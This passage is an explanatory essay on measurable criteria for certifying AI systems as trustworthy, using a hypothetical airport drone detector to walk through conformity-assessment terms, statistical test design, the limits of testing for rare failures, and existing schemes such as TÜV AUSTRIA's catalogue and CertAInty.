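# Measurable criteria for certifying that AI systems are trustworthy

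## What certification is and the four criteria for a usable measurement

Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. People use it when they cannot check for themselves. For example, a shopper cannot audit a food factory, and a company cannot easily inspect the information security of every firm that holds its data. Governments, standards bodies and engineers now want certificates that an AI system is trustworthy enough for a given use. Much of the evidence for such a certificate has to come from measurement, but it is still an open question what properties a measurement needs before it can support one.

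An airport is considering buying a system that detects drones. Cameras watch the sky around the runways, and a trained model searches each image and alerts the control tower when it finds a drone. Before the purchase, both the airport and the aviation regulator want to know whether the system works. They have the maker's brochure, but no reason to rely on it alone. The system and all its figures are hypothetical, but engineers do build and test drone detectors of this sort.

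### Who states the requirement, who checks, who decides

The standard vocabulary comes from *Conformity assessment* (2020), published by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC). Its broad term, conformity assessment, covers any demonstration that an object meets specified requirements. The object can be a product, process, service, claim, person or organisation. This breadth matters for AI because a certificate for the drone detector and a certificate for the company that makes it are different claims. A buyer who confuses them may believe that someone tested the cameras when the assessor only read the company's procedures.

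Certification starts with a requirement, which can come from a regulation, a technical specification or a standard. In Europe, a harmonised standard gives those who follow it a presumption of conformity with the law. ISO/IEC allow requirements to be general or detailed, so "the detector shall be robust" and "the detector shall miss no more than two drones in a hundred" both qualify. A scheme owner, which can be a public authority, a trade association or the certifying body itself, sets out which objects the scheme covers, which requirements apply and how to check them.

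Next, somebody gathers evidence. In a test, a laboratory determines some characteristic of the object by a set procedure, for example by flying drones past the cameras and counting how many the model reports. In an audit, an assessor collects information, often about how an organisation works, and judges how far it meets the requirements. A reviewer then considers whether the evidence is suitable and adequate, and a decision follows on whether it demonstrates that the object meets the requirements. The statement, called an attestation in the vocabulary, is issued only after that decision.

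An attestation is a declaration if the maker of the detector issues it, and a certification if the issuer is independent of the maker and has no interest of its own as a user. A consultant who works for the maker and under its control still counts as the maker, so an attestation from that consultant is a declaration. The entry for *first-party attestation* in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, deprecates the term "self-certification" because readers may take it for the work of a certification body.

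A declaration can rest on the same tests as a certificate and be just as true. But according to *Self-certification is not a real thing*, by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF), it lacks an unbiased appraisal and any evidence that competent people made a thorough assessment. The IAF was an association from the accreditation business, so it had an interest in promoting paid third parties. It did concede that a company is at least being honest if it openly declares its own compliance and claims no certificate. The airport can accept a declaration too, but it then has only the maker's word that the maker chose fair tests, ran all of them and reported the days when the system did badly.

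An independent certifier also needs someone to vouch for it. Accreditation is a third party's formal attestation that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent in particular activities. After issuing a certificate, the certifier can repeat its checks, which ISO/IEC call surveillance, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the object no longer meets the requirements. The same vocabulary includes a warning, which buyers tend to miss, that a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any legal guarantee.

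Most certificates in daily business concern management systems. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives ISO 9001, the quality management standard, as the most familiar example, along with ISO/IEC 27001 for information security. For AI, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) considered both voluntary and compulsory certification. NTIA's *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) puts the burden of proof on the companies that release AI systems and treats independent evaluation as a prerequisite for any certificate. The agency thought a voluntary scheme could help buyers navigate the market if it were rigorous and independent enough, but judged compulsory certification of all AI systems impractical. Some commenters wanted licences for high-risk foundation models, while others objected that licensing would protect large incumbents from start-ups. Both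 voluntary and compulsory certification require deciding what the independent body would check.

### Seven characteristics without a pass mark

The obvious place to look for requirements is the list of properties that a trustworthy system should have. In the United States the usual list comes from NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency. The framework has seven trustworthiness characteristics:

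- valid and reliable: objective evidence confirms that the system suits its intended use, and it performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions;
- safe: under defined conditions, the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unauthorised access, and recovers from unexpected events;
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and somebody answers for the results;
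- explainable and interpretable: people can find out how the system reached an output and what that output means for their purpose;
- privacy-enhanced: its design protects values such as anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data;
- fair, with harmful bias managed: its makers and users deal with bias in data, in algorithms, in institutions and in human judgment.

None of these is yet something a system can pass or fail. The definition of reliability, which NIST borrows from an ISO/IEC specification, leaves three things unspecified: the performance required, the length of time and the conditions. For the airport, these could be "reports 98 of every 100 drones within a kilometre, over a full year, in daylight and without fog". A cautious regulator would remove "in daylight", since drones also fly at night, and a detector that had passed might then fail, even though the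 definition of reliability is the same. The definition of safety also leaves the conditions unspecified, in the phrase "under defined conditions".

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the framework's chapter on the characteristics of trustworthy AI, deliberately leaves the choice of metrics and exact threshold values to human judgment. The framework also prescribes no risk tolerance, on the ground that acceptable risk depends heavily on the application and the organisation. This is sensible for a guide that any company in any sector may use, but it means a company can follow the whole guide without its system ever facing a test it could fail.

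NIST acknowledged in 2023 that experts had no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure trustworthiness. It also warned that organisations can oversimplify metrics, game them or come to rely on them in unexpected ways. For example, a model may score well for making fairly balanced predictions across demographic groups even though people with disabilities cannot use the system at all, so the score would not establish whether the system is fair.

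The characteristics can also conflict. When data are sparse, techniques that protect privacy can reduce accuracy, and NIST notes that analysis can reveal this trade-off but not how to resolve it. Adding up scores for the seven characteristics would not help, because NIST considers a system only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic, so high security does not make up for treating people unfairly.

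Some researchers doubt that the list is neutral. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two leading AI ethics conferences. They found that the papers strongly emphasized technical precision at the expense of social and ethical considerations, and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped partly by those with the power to define it. This is a problem for certification because a scheme that relies on numbers will tend to favor characteristics that already have them, such as accuracy, and may neglect accountability, which has no agreed unit of measurement.

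NIST's list may change because the agency is revising the framework. According to a notice that NIST later added to its *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of these is among the seven items on the list, though diversity, equity and inclusion borders on fairness. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure, which its *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes as a guide to risk management practices for operators.

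### The four criteria

Certification needs a way to connect a word like "reliable" with evidence that an independent body can check. Darling, Hesu and colleagues (2026) at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, call this link a measurement mechanism in *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI*. Their paper covers embodied AI, which senses and acts in the physical world through machines such as robots and drones. They argue that a certifiable system needs a structured framework for assessment, a numerical scoring method, and methods for handling trade-offs between goals. They set four criteria for the mechanisms that produce the scores.

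A mechanism should yield numerical metrics with clear thresholds. For the airport, an obvious metric is the miss rate, the share of drones in view that the model fails to report. The threshold is the value at which the decision changes: the detector passes at 2% and fails at 3%. Without a threshold, the certifier has to decide by feel. The metric also has to be defined, because otherwise two honest certifiers could apply the same threshold to the same cameras and reach opposite results.

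The outputs should also trigger decisions, a criterion that many impressive dashboards fail. Suppose the miss rate doubles in fog. The measurement improves safety if the airport responds by posting human spotters on foggy days, but not if the airport only adds a line to an annual report.

Darling and colleagues also ask for formal properties where possible. A formal property is a mathematical statement about the system that holds whenever its assumptions hold. "Where possible" is a large concession but a necessary one, because nobody can write down in mathematics what every drone looks like, so nobody can prove that the detector finds every drone. An engineer may still be able to prove something narrower, for instance that a slight change in brightness will never change the model's answer on a particular image.

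The remaining criterion, lifecycle coverage, requires the mechanisms together to cover both development and operation, though no single mechanism has to cover both. Darling and colleagues announce four criteria but number only three, and they introduce this one in a separate paragraph afterward. A proof completed before release cannot show whether dirt has since collected on the lens, and a monitor on the live video cannot help anybody choose between two designs. Requiring every mechanism to span the whole lifecycle would exclude both, but together they can satisfy the criterion. A certifier should therefore look for gaps in the set of mechanisms.

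The lifecycle requirement is the best supported of the four because others have reached it independently. NIST noted that measuring a risk early in a system's life can give different results from measuring it later, and that laboratory results may not match what happens in real use. NTIA held that responsibility for proving claims about a system should continue throughout its life. *Rethinking Safety Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Levy, 2026) describes researchers at the University of Texas at Austin who work on driverless cars and robots and are exploring a form of certification that continues as the system and its surroundings change. They object that traditional certification evaluates a system only once, against a fixed set of assumptions.

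### Checklists, ladders and proofs

Darling and colleagues contrast their criteria with a more familiar way of grading, the yes/no checklist that an assessor fills in from documents. Their example is a 2025 maturity model for explainable AI by Muñoz-Ordóñez and colleagues. A maturity model is a scale made up of levels, and organisations have long used such scales in software engineering to rate how well they develop their products.

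The Sandia group objects to ticking boxes because a checklist can record that documents exist without measuring how well a system performs. If two suppliers each offer the airport a detector with a test plan, a risk register and a document on limitations, both get the same row of yeses, even if one detector misses five times as many drones as the other. A checklist does suit some questions, such as whether the airport has named a person who can switch the system off, where a numerical score would add nothing. The objection applies when assessors rely on documents in place of behaviour they could have measured.

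Darling and colleagues replace the checklist with a sketch of a five-level scale for robustness, the ability to keep performing when circumstances vary. The scale runs from informal testing at the bottom to formal verification at the top, which means proving that the system satisfies a precise property for every input in a defined set. They call the scale notional, and it is best treated that way.

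Informal testing and formal verification are kinds of evidence, so the ladder ranks how well somebody has established a system's robustness, not how robust the system is. The airport's detector could reach the top rung with a proof about tiny changes in brightness and still miss every drone that flies in front of a cloud. A rival on a lower rung, tested carefully for a thousand hours in bad weather, might be the better choice. Each level would have to specify the property and the range of conditions it covers before anyone could compare two systems by their rungs.

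Embodied AI has at least two graded scales, the earlier of which is a sketch. The later one, from *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), has a more cautious purpose. It has six grades, from T0 (no substantiated trustworthiness) to T5 (trustworthiness that lasts while the system changes under proper governance). Its intended uses include comparing systems, setting limits on deployment and preparing future standards, but the paper explicitly excludes certification.

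### Uncertainty as the worked example

To show that their criteria can be met, Darling and colleagues apply them to uncertainty quantification, a family of methods that estimate how reliable each of a model's outputs is. A drone detector, for example, can attach a measure of doubt to each answer of "drone" or "no drone". One common technique trains several networks for the same task and compares their answers. The more the answers differ, the higher the uncertainty.

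Uncertainty fits the criteria well. It is a number, so an engineer can set a threshold on it. When uncertainty crosses the threshold, the system can hand the image to a human or switch to a simpler fallback. Some methods have a formal property, notably conformal prediction, which outputs sets of answers that contain the true one at a chosen average rate. Uncertainty is also useful both before and after deployment. During development, high uncertainty on images taken at dusk suggests that the training data contain too few of them. In operation, a slow rise over several weeks may be an early sign that something about the cameras or the drones has changed.

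All this depends on the model being more uncertain when it is wrong. A detector that confidently mistakes drones for gulls produces low uncertainty and a false sense of security. Darling and colleagues examined this condition empirically in a case study on detecting uncrewed aircraft. They report a preliminary correlation between uncertainty and error but leave the choice of threshold open.

That is encouraging, but it is not enough for a certifier. If an answer is simply right or wrong, a positive correlation means that average uncertainty is higher on the wrong answers than on the right ones. A certifier also needs to know what share of the wrong answers, and what share of the right answers, have uncertainty above the threshold *t*. Say the airport's model is wrong on 50 of 1,000 test images. With a high threshold, the system might flag 30 of the 50 errors, along with 40 of the 950 correct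 answers. With a lower one, it might flag 45 errors and 300 correct answers. The correlation is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold, but the staff have 70 images to check in the first case and 345 in the second.

Raising more flags does not always make a system safer. Darling and colleagues cite a 2012 review by Cvach of alarms on medical monitors, which linked high rates of false alarms to delayed or missed responses to real threats. Similarly, a control tower operator who has dismissed three hundred false alarms caused by gulls may well dismiss an alarm caused by a drone.

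The case study is incomplete by its own first criterion because it has a metric but no clear threshold. More importantly, Darling and colleagues propose the four criteria but do not validate them. They don't use the criteria to certify any system, or compare systems that meet them with systems that do not. Validating the criteria would require running a certification scheme on them and checking whether the detectors that pass fail less often in service. For now, the only reasons to accept the criteria are the arguments for them, which are good for thresholds and lifecycle coverage but less settled for formal properties, where much depends on what turns out to be possible.

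People who agree that certificates need better evidence disagree about what a certifier should examine. Some would test the detector's performance on a fair sample of the situations it will meet, and pass it only if the results are good enough for the risks at that airport. Others would certify the provider's process, because a company that manages risks, keeps records and monitors its products after release is more likely to build a sound detector and to repair a faulty one. A third group wants a mathematical guarantee wherever one is possible, since a finite number of test flights cannot cover every condition the detector might meet. A fourth would base the certificate on an assurance case, a structured argument in which test results, audits and proofs each support a stated reason for accepting this system for this use.

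## The case for certifying measured performance

The argument for certifying performance starts from how engineers build a trained model. In ordinary software, a programmer decides what the program does, and a reviewer can compare the code with its specification. In machine learning, an algorithm adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the model does well on a set of examples, and nobody can predict how the model will treat a new image. A drone detector may find the drone in three photographs and miss it in a fourth that looks much the same to a person.

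Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, conclude that any claim about how well an AI system works must be statistical. Testers must draw cases at random from the situations in which people will use the system, run the finished model on them and count the failures, much as medical researchers measure a drug's effect in a randomised study. They call the quality that such a test can establish functional trustworthiness. It requires a definition of the application domain precise enough to sample from, minimum performance requirements that follow from the risks, and a statistical test on independently drawn cases.

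They were criticizing the 2023 draft of the EU's AI Act, which they thought demanded a huge volume of documentation but set no testable level of quality. They also value human oversight, logging and protection against attacks, but put the tested quality of the function first. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing company that sells certificates of this kind, so he has a business interest in the position. The argument does not depend on that interest, since an airport that buys a detector with immaculate documents but an unknown miss rate still doesn't know how well it will work.

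### A domain that someone can sample from

TÜV AUSTRIA has applied the idea in an audit catalogue, which it develops with Johannes Kepler University Linz and other partners. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) presented the first version, which covered low-stakes uses of supervised learning (training on examples with known answers). *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes its later form and typical faults that the company's auditors have encountered in practice.

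The maker defines the application domain in three parts: a description of how the cases arise and where the system will operate, a list of technical conditions that an input must satisfy, and a sampling procedure that an outsider could follow to draw fresh cases and repeat the measurement. For the airport, the description might cover every drone between 250 grams and 25 kilograms that comes within a kilometre of a runway, at any hour and in any weather in which aircraft fly. The technical conditions would specify the camera, its resolution and how often staff clean the lens. The sampling procedure might have the tester pick a random hour in the coming year, a random drone model from those on sale in the country and a random flight path, then fly the drone along that path at that hour.

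The choice of sampling procedure can greatly change a system's measured accuracy. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that looks for scratches in painted metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. If it judges 85% of the blue parts correctly but only 5% of the red ones, its accuracy is 69% on a simple random sample from the production line and 45% on a sample with equal numbers of each colour. Both figures are correct, but the first is the chance of a right verdict on the next part off the line and the second is the average over the two colours. A buyer who sees only "69% accurate" cannot tell that the system misjudges 95% of red parts.

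A paint shop can take parts off its own line to test, but intruding drones are rare and the airport has no list of them to draw from, so the tester has to stage flights. The resulting miss rate holds for flights staged in that way, and the real rate will differ if real intruders prefer dusk or fly lower than the test pilots. Nessler and colleagues accept that nobody can write down a realistic domain as a mathematical distribution, so they ask for a description in words that informed people outside the project would all understand in the same way.

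That also gives Schweighofer and colleagues a meaning for "representative", a word that Article 10 of the AI Act applies to test data. They point out that the word has no exact definition for the large, complex datasets of machine learning. On their reading, test data are representative if the tester drew them independently and at random by the stated procedure. Where people read the text differently, the standard is the understanding of an "average informed user", modelled on the average consumer in product liability law. Representativeness then depends on how the tester collected the data, so an expert cannot establish it by looking through drone photographs and finding them varied enough. Even with this standard, engineers could disagree about whether a foam glider counts as a drone, and the certifier has to decide that before the first flight.

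The auditors list poorly defined domains among the faults. In one example, the makers trained and tested a system only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but intended it for use all over Europe. In another, the makers simulated difficult operating conditions by putting filters on ordinary images, so neither the training data nor the test data included the real conditions. A detector trained and tested only on simulated fog could have a very low miss rate in the test and still be of little use in real fog.

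### From a risk to a minimum

In ordinary engineering, a risk analyst usually takes the likelihood of a failure as given and works out what to do about it. Nessler and colleagues reverse this for machine learning. The developer can still change how often a model errs, so the risk analysis should set a target for that likelihood, and the test should check the model against the target. Suppose that 50 drones a year stray towards the runways, and that the airport and its regulator can accept one miss among them. The limit on the miss rate is then 1 in 50, or 2%. (Who should decide what is acceptable is a dispute of its own.)

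A badly chosen metric can make the limit worthless. If only one image in a hundred contains a drone, a model that always outputs "no drone" is 99% accurate. The auditors list relying on accuracy alone as a typical mistake because it can leave out recall (the share of real drones that the model detects) and precision (the share of its detections that are real drones). The airport would want a limit on each, since a detector can easily avoid missing drones by flagging every gull as one.

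Some requirements can't sensibly be measured with a number. For example, an auditor has to judge qualitatively whether a person can intervene in time, which the catalogue calls user controllability. Fairness can be measured numerically. The maker chooses a measure, such as the difference between two groups in the share of favourable decisions, and sets its permitted value before the test. But Schweighofer and colleagues note that common definitions of fairness are generally incompatible, so the same system can pass under one and fail under another.

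### Fresh cases, and how they become contaminated

A test measures performance on unseen cases only if no information about those cases has reached the training process. Nessler and colleagues apply this rule to the engineers' knowledge too, because a developer who has looked through the test images may choose a design that suits those images. The tester should therefore draw the cases after training has finished.

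Certification cannot rely on a fixed test set. Fixed sets are standard in machine learning research, where public benchmarks are useful for comparing methods. But once a commercial certificate depended on one, nobody could rule out that some of its contents would end up in training data. A certifier therefore needs new cases for every certificate, and outsiders who want to check the result have to repeat the sampling procedure.

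Developers can leak test information into a model without intending to cheat. Schweighofer and colleagues recall an early version of a well-known model for detecting pneumonia, which used 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. Its developers split the images at random into 80% for training and 20% for validation, so X-rays of the same patient appeared in both sets, and the model learned features of individual patients. When the developers later kept each patient's images together, performance fell. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found the same fault in video, with frames from one sequence in both the training and the test data. They have also found that some developers rescaled the data or selected the input variables before setting the test cases aside, which lets the test data influence the model through averages and correlations.

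Related frames are not separate trials, even when all of them are in the test set, so the airport test should count each flight as one trial. Suppose the tester films 50 flights and takes 20 frames from each. If frames from the same flight tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.5, the standard survey formula divides the 1,000 frames by 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The frames then carry about as much information as 95 independent ones.

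Nessler and colleagues regard a legal rule that training data must be "representative" or "unbiased" as futile at best, because training does not give every example equal weight, and a developer may have good reason to include far more foggy images than would occur naturally. They would judge the finished model by its performance instead. The catalogue that grew out of this position still has sections on data collection and data analysis, and it requires the data to cover the application domain. The two are compatible if the auditor uses the training data to find likely weaknesses and never accepts its quality as a substitute for measured performance.

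### The test in numbers

The test starts from the assumption that the detector is not good enough, and the results have to overturn it. Here the assumption is that the true miss rate is 2% or more. If a detector misses each drone with probability *p*, independently, then the chance of at most *c* misses in *n* flights is given by the binomial formula:

P(X ≤ c) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 0 to k = c

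where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the *n* flights are the misses. With 1,000 flights and a miss rate of exactly 2%, the chance of 12 or fewer misses is 3.8%, and the chance of 13 or fewer is 6.4%. At the usual 5% level, the certifier accepts at most a 5% chance of passing a detector that is no better than the limit. The detector therefore passes with 12 misses and fails with 13, even though 13 in 1,000 is only 1.3%.

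The margin helps protect the airport from detectors that miss too many drones, but it also makes a maker's detector more likely to fail when it is good enough. The table gives a detector's chance of passing for three true miss rates and two test lengths. In a test of 10,000 flights, a detector can miss up to 176 drones and still pass.

| True miss rate | Chance of passing, 1,000 flights | Chance of passing, 10,000 flights |
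|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 4% |
| 1.5% | 27% | 98% |
| 1% | 79% | over 99% |

A detector with a true miss rate of 1.5% satisfies the requirement but fails the shorter test about three times in four. Failing that test is therefore poor evidence that a detector is bad. The maker can respond by improving the detector or running a longer test, both of which cost money.

Schweighofer and colleagues work through a smaller case, with a minimum accuracy of 90% and an observed accuracy of 94%. On 100 samples, a system with a true accuracy of 90% would score 94% or higher by luck 11.7% of the time, so the result does not pass at the 5% level. On 200 samples, that probability drops to 3.2%, and the same score passes. For this reason, Adel, Bilson and colleagues (2024), in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Context of Metrology*, insist that a measurement without a stated uncertainty is incomplete.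 They work at the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, where this basic rule applies to thermometers as well as neural networks.

A requirement for a particular condition needs its own sample. If one test flight in ten takes place at night, 1,000 flights include about 100 night flights. A detector with a night-time miss rate of exactly 2% would miss nothing in 100 flights 13% of the time, so even a perfect score on the night flights could not establish that the detector meets the 2% limit at night. The tester would need at least 149 night flights without a miss. A detector that misses 10% of drones at night and 0.5% by day has an overall miss rate of 1.45%, so it could pass overall despite a serious weakness at night.

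Testing several requirements on the same data raises the chance of a mistake. If a system is exactly at the limit on ten independent requirements, and each test has a 5% chance of passing it wrongly, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 40%. The catalogue requires the error rate across all the tests to stay within the chosen level. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides that level by the number of tests, so each of the ten would run at 0.5%. This is stricter than necessary if the certificate depends on passing every test, because even without the correction, a system that falls short on one requirement has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it. The correction matters more when a certificate lists separate results, or when a maker keeps submitting new versions until one passes.

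### What the result covers, and what the auditors found

A test covers only the domain that the tester sampled, and conditions at the airport can change. Pilots may start flying a new type of drone, or a building site may fill the air with dust. According to Schweighofer's group, if the right answer for each input stays the same, a model's error rate can change by at most the total variation distance between the old and new mix of inputs. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two mixes assign to any set of inputs. With a distance of 0.1, a miss rate of 1% could rise to as much as 11%. The auditors list failure to detect such shifts among the typical faults of deployed systems. They have also found fallbacks that leave no record when they take over, so the operator cannot trace what went wrong.

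Random testing also reveals little about how a model handles deliberate attacks, such as a hostile pilot painting a drone to look like a gull. Attackers look for the rare inputs on which a model fails, and a random sample will seldom contain them. Nessler and colleagues accept this and treat resistance to attack separately, since their test does not measure it.

The catalogue covers more than the statistical test. Its functional requirements fill thirteen sections, from the definition of the use case to the technical documentation, and other parts cover secure software development, ethics and data privacy. TÜV AUSTRIA inspects the documents, interviews the developers and examines the models before it issues a certificate. It then reviews the certificate each year.

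For a buyer, the scheme has two non-statistical weaknesses. According to *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues* (2025), the full catalogue is not public, so other auditors cannot use it directly, and an airport would have to take the details of the requirements on trust. Schweighofer and colleagues also state that their approach is neither part of an accredited scheme nor the assessment by a notified body that the AI Act requires for some systems. Their list of typical faults is good evidence that developers make these mistakes, but it includes no counts, so it does not establish how common they are. It also does not establish whether certified systems fail less often in use.

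### CertAInty, a scheme that starts from the rules

While TÜV AUSTRIA starts from a statistical test and adds requirements around it, the Swiss scheme CertAInty starts from existing rules and looks for methods to check compliance with them. Researchers at ZHAW, a university of applied sciences near Zurich, developed it with the certification company CertX. In *AI Assessment in Practice*, Forster, Schilling and colleagues derived a set of objectives from 38 source documents, including standards, guidelines and EU legislation. Each objective has one or more "means of compliance", which can be a process, a document or a technical method. The group identified 95 technical methods in the research literature, covering properties such as explainability and robustness.

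For reliability alone, the scheme has 36 objectives and 105 means of compliance. Its assessors divide the possible inputs into regular cases with small disturbances, robustness cases with larger ones, and cases outside the domain, where the system should detect its own errors. At the airport, examples would be a drone in clear weather, a drone in heavy rain, and a camera full of spiders. The researchers chose 50 methods and 35 metrics for practical trials, partly based on how long they take to run. They then tried the workflow on two systems, one that classifies skin lesions and one that detects vehicles on construction sites. An automated pipeline can repeat the tests whenever the developer changes the model or the data.

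CertAInty covers more than a test of the miss rate, but it is less definite about what counts as passing. One of its objectives requires the applicant to define performance metrics. The means of compliance are to choose suitable metrics, define the expected performance on the training, validation and test data, and justify the choice. An applicant whose system had a miss rate of 10% could meet this objective if the certifier accepted the justification. CertAInty names methods for measuring the characteristics, which NIST's framework does not, but in this example both leave the threshold to somebody's judgment.

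Forster and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme did not yet cover fairness, which has no universally accepted metrics. They also think large language models need new requirements and methods. According to ZHAW, CertX already uses the framework in its assessments. The two trials show that the workflow can run on real systems, but they do not show that it separates good systems from bad ones.

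### Failures too rare to count

A test can check whether a system's failure rate is below 2%. But for some systems the acceptable failure rate is so low that no practical test could confirm it, which is the main objection to relying on measured performance.

A system with failure probability *p* gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After *n* such trials, the 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which that probability falls to 5%. For large *n*, the bound is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A thousand flights without a failure therefore support a claim that the failure probability is at most 0.3% per flight, and a claim of 0.003% would take 100,000 flights. The same rule applies to failures per hour. Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures in an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one per billion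 flight hours. To show that by testing alone, engineers would have to run the system for about three billion hours without a failure, which would take about 340,000 years with one copy or 340 years with a thousand copies running in parallel.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that confirming the very low failure rates required of such software would take an impossible amount of testing. They also showed that engineers can't avoid the problem by installing several independently written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities together. That calculation is valid only if the programs fail independently, and confirming this at such low rates would also take an impossible amount of testing.

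Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar result in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They showed that if an assessor has no other evidence, a system that has run for a given time without failing, such as a year, has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* in 2016. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years.

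Nessler and colleagues concede that high confidence often requires very many samples. They allow testers to sample critical regions of the domain more heavily and adjust the calculation, if a precise mathematical argument supports it. Suppose one flight in 10,000 takes place in freezing fog. If the detector finds the drone in all of 3,000 such flights, its miss rate in freezing fog is at most about 0.1%, and freezing fog adds at most one miss in ten million flights to the total. Reaching that figure by ordinary random sampling would take 30 million flights. But testers can reduce the number of flights this way only for dangers they have thought of and whose frequency they know.

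### Adding evidence from before the test

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how the maker designed it or how similar products have performed. Bayesian statistics can combine this knowledge with test results. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and colleagues set out in 2011, the assessor states one or two limited beliefs, and the method uses the least favourable distribution that fits them. This eases the usual worry about Bayesian statistics, which is that it requires a complete prior distribution, a probability for every possible failure rate, and nobody can honestly supply one.

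For example, an assessor who has studied a system is 90% confident that it fails in no more than 1 trial in 10,000. The maker wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that it fails in no more than 1 in 1,000. Since the assessor has said nothing else, the method places the favourable 90% of probability exactly at 1 in 10,000 and the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* trials without failure, confidence in the claim is at least

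θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

where θ is 0.9, ε is 0.0001 and b is 0.001. The result reaches 95% after about 830 trials, compared with about 3,000 for testing alone.

That meaningfully reduces the testing needed for a modest claim. But for a claim of one failure per billion hours, an assessor who began with the same 90% confidence in a rate ten times lower would still have to run the system for about 830 million hours, or 95,000 years. An assessor who began with 95% confidence in the lower rate would need no test, but the claim would rest entirely on the assessor's judgment. For extremely rare failures, most of the confidence has to come from something other than testing, such as the maker's process, a proof or a structured argument.

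### Evidence from the road

The other reply to the objection is to collect a very large record of the system in use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published an analysis of 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver, up to June 2026. It found 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. There were roughly 180 injury crashes, compared with about 1,020 expected at the human rate, and about 3 serious ones, compared with 58 expected.

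The comparison takes care because companies and the police count crashes differently. Waymo's cases come from reports that US law requires driverless car operators to file, including for very minor contacts. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same areas and on the same kinds of road. Waymo weights the human rate towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It also corrects the human rate of injury crashes for the estimated 32% that people never report to the police. It makes no such correction for serious injuries, so if drivers leave some of those unreported too, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

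The result also depends on whether the comparison counts crashes or crashed vehicles. The average crash in police records involves 1.8 vehicles, so the human rate per mile is much lower when counted in crashes than in crashed vehicles. Waymo counts crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. Comparing its crashed vehicles with human crashes would make its cars look nearly twice as bad as they are.

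Waymo's crash data is much stronger evidence than any test before release could provide. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers. Waymo's own staff wrote most of them, but outsiders can download the data and repeat the calculation. The reduction in injury crashes ranges from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, which is too large to be plausibly explained by chance.

The record still has limits as a basis for a certificate. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few motorway miles for a comparison, and none of its cities has much snow. The comparison is adjusted for location but not for time of day. The human benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result is an improvement on present traffic but not necessarily on a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also pools miles from many software and hardware releases, because separating them would weaken the statistics.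 But Nessler and colleagues would have a certifier test one finished model, and a new release has hardly any record of its own.

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers 271 million miles too short a distance for a statistically significant result. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance. Even a record of no deaths would have narrowly missed significance at the 5% level, because cars with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 5.2% chance of achieving it.

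The greatest difficulty for a certifier is that Waymo had to put its cars on the road before it could have a crash record. Waymo decides whether a new release is safe enough before deploying it, using internal approval procedures and a formal safety case. It uses the crash record only afterwards, to check whether those decisions were sound.

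## The case for certifying the provider's process

A test result applies to one model, which the provider will probably replace within months. The people and procedures that produced it usually stay, so a certifier can examine them instead. For the drone detector, an assessor would look at how the maker's engineers define its job, who chooses the test flights, what happens after a bad result, and who handles an airport's report of a missed drone.

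Supporters of this approach argue first that AI changes faster than standards can be written. The European Commission asked for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and the first one took legal effect in October 2026. A detailed test method fixed at the start would have been designed for the models of 2023. A requirement to plan tests, run them and act on the results stays useful for much longer.

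A single pass mark would also suit very few users. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, note that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. Even with the same drone detector, a festival organiser looking for stray camera drones could accept a miss rate that an airport could not.

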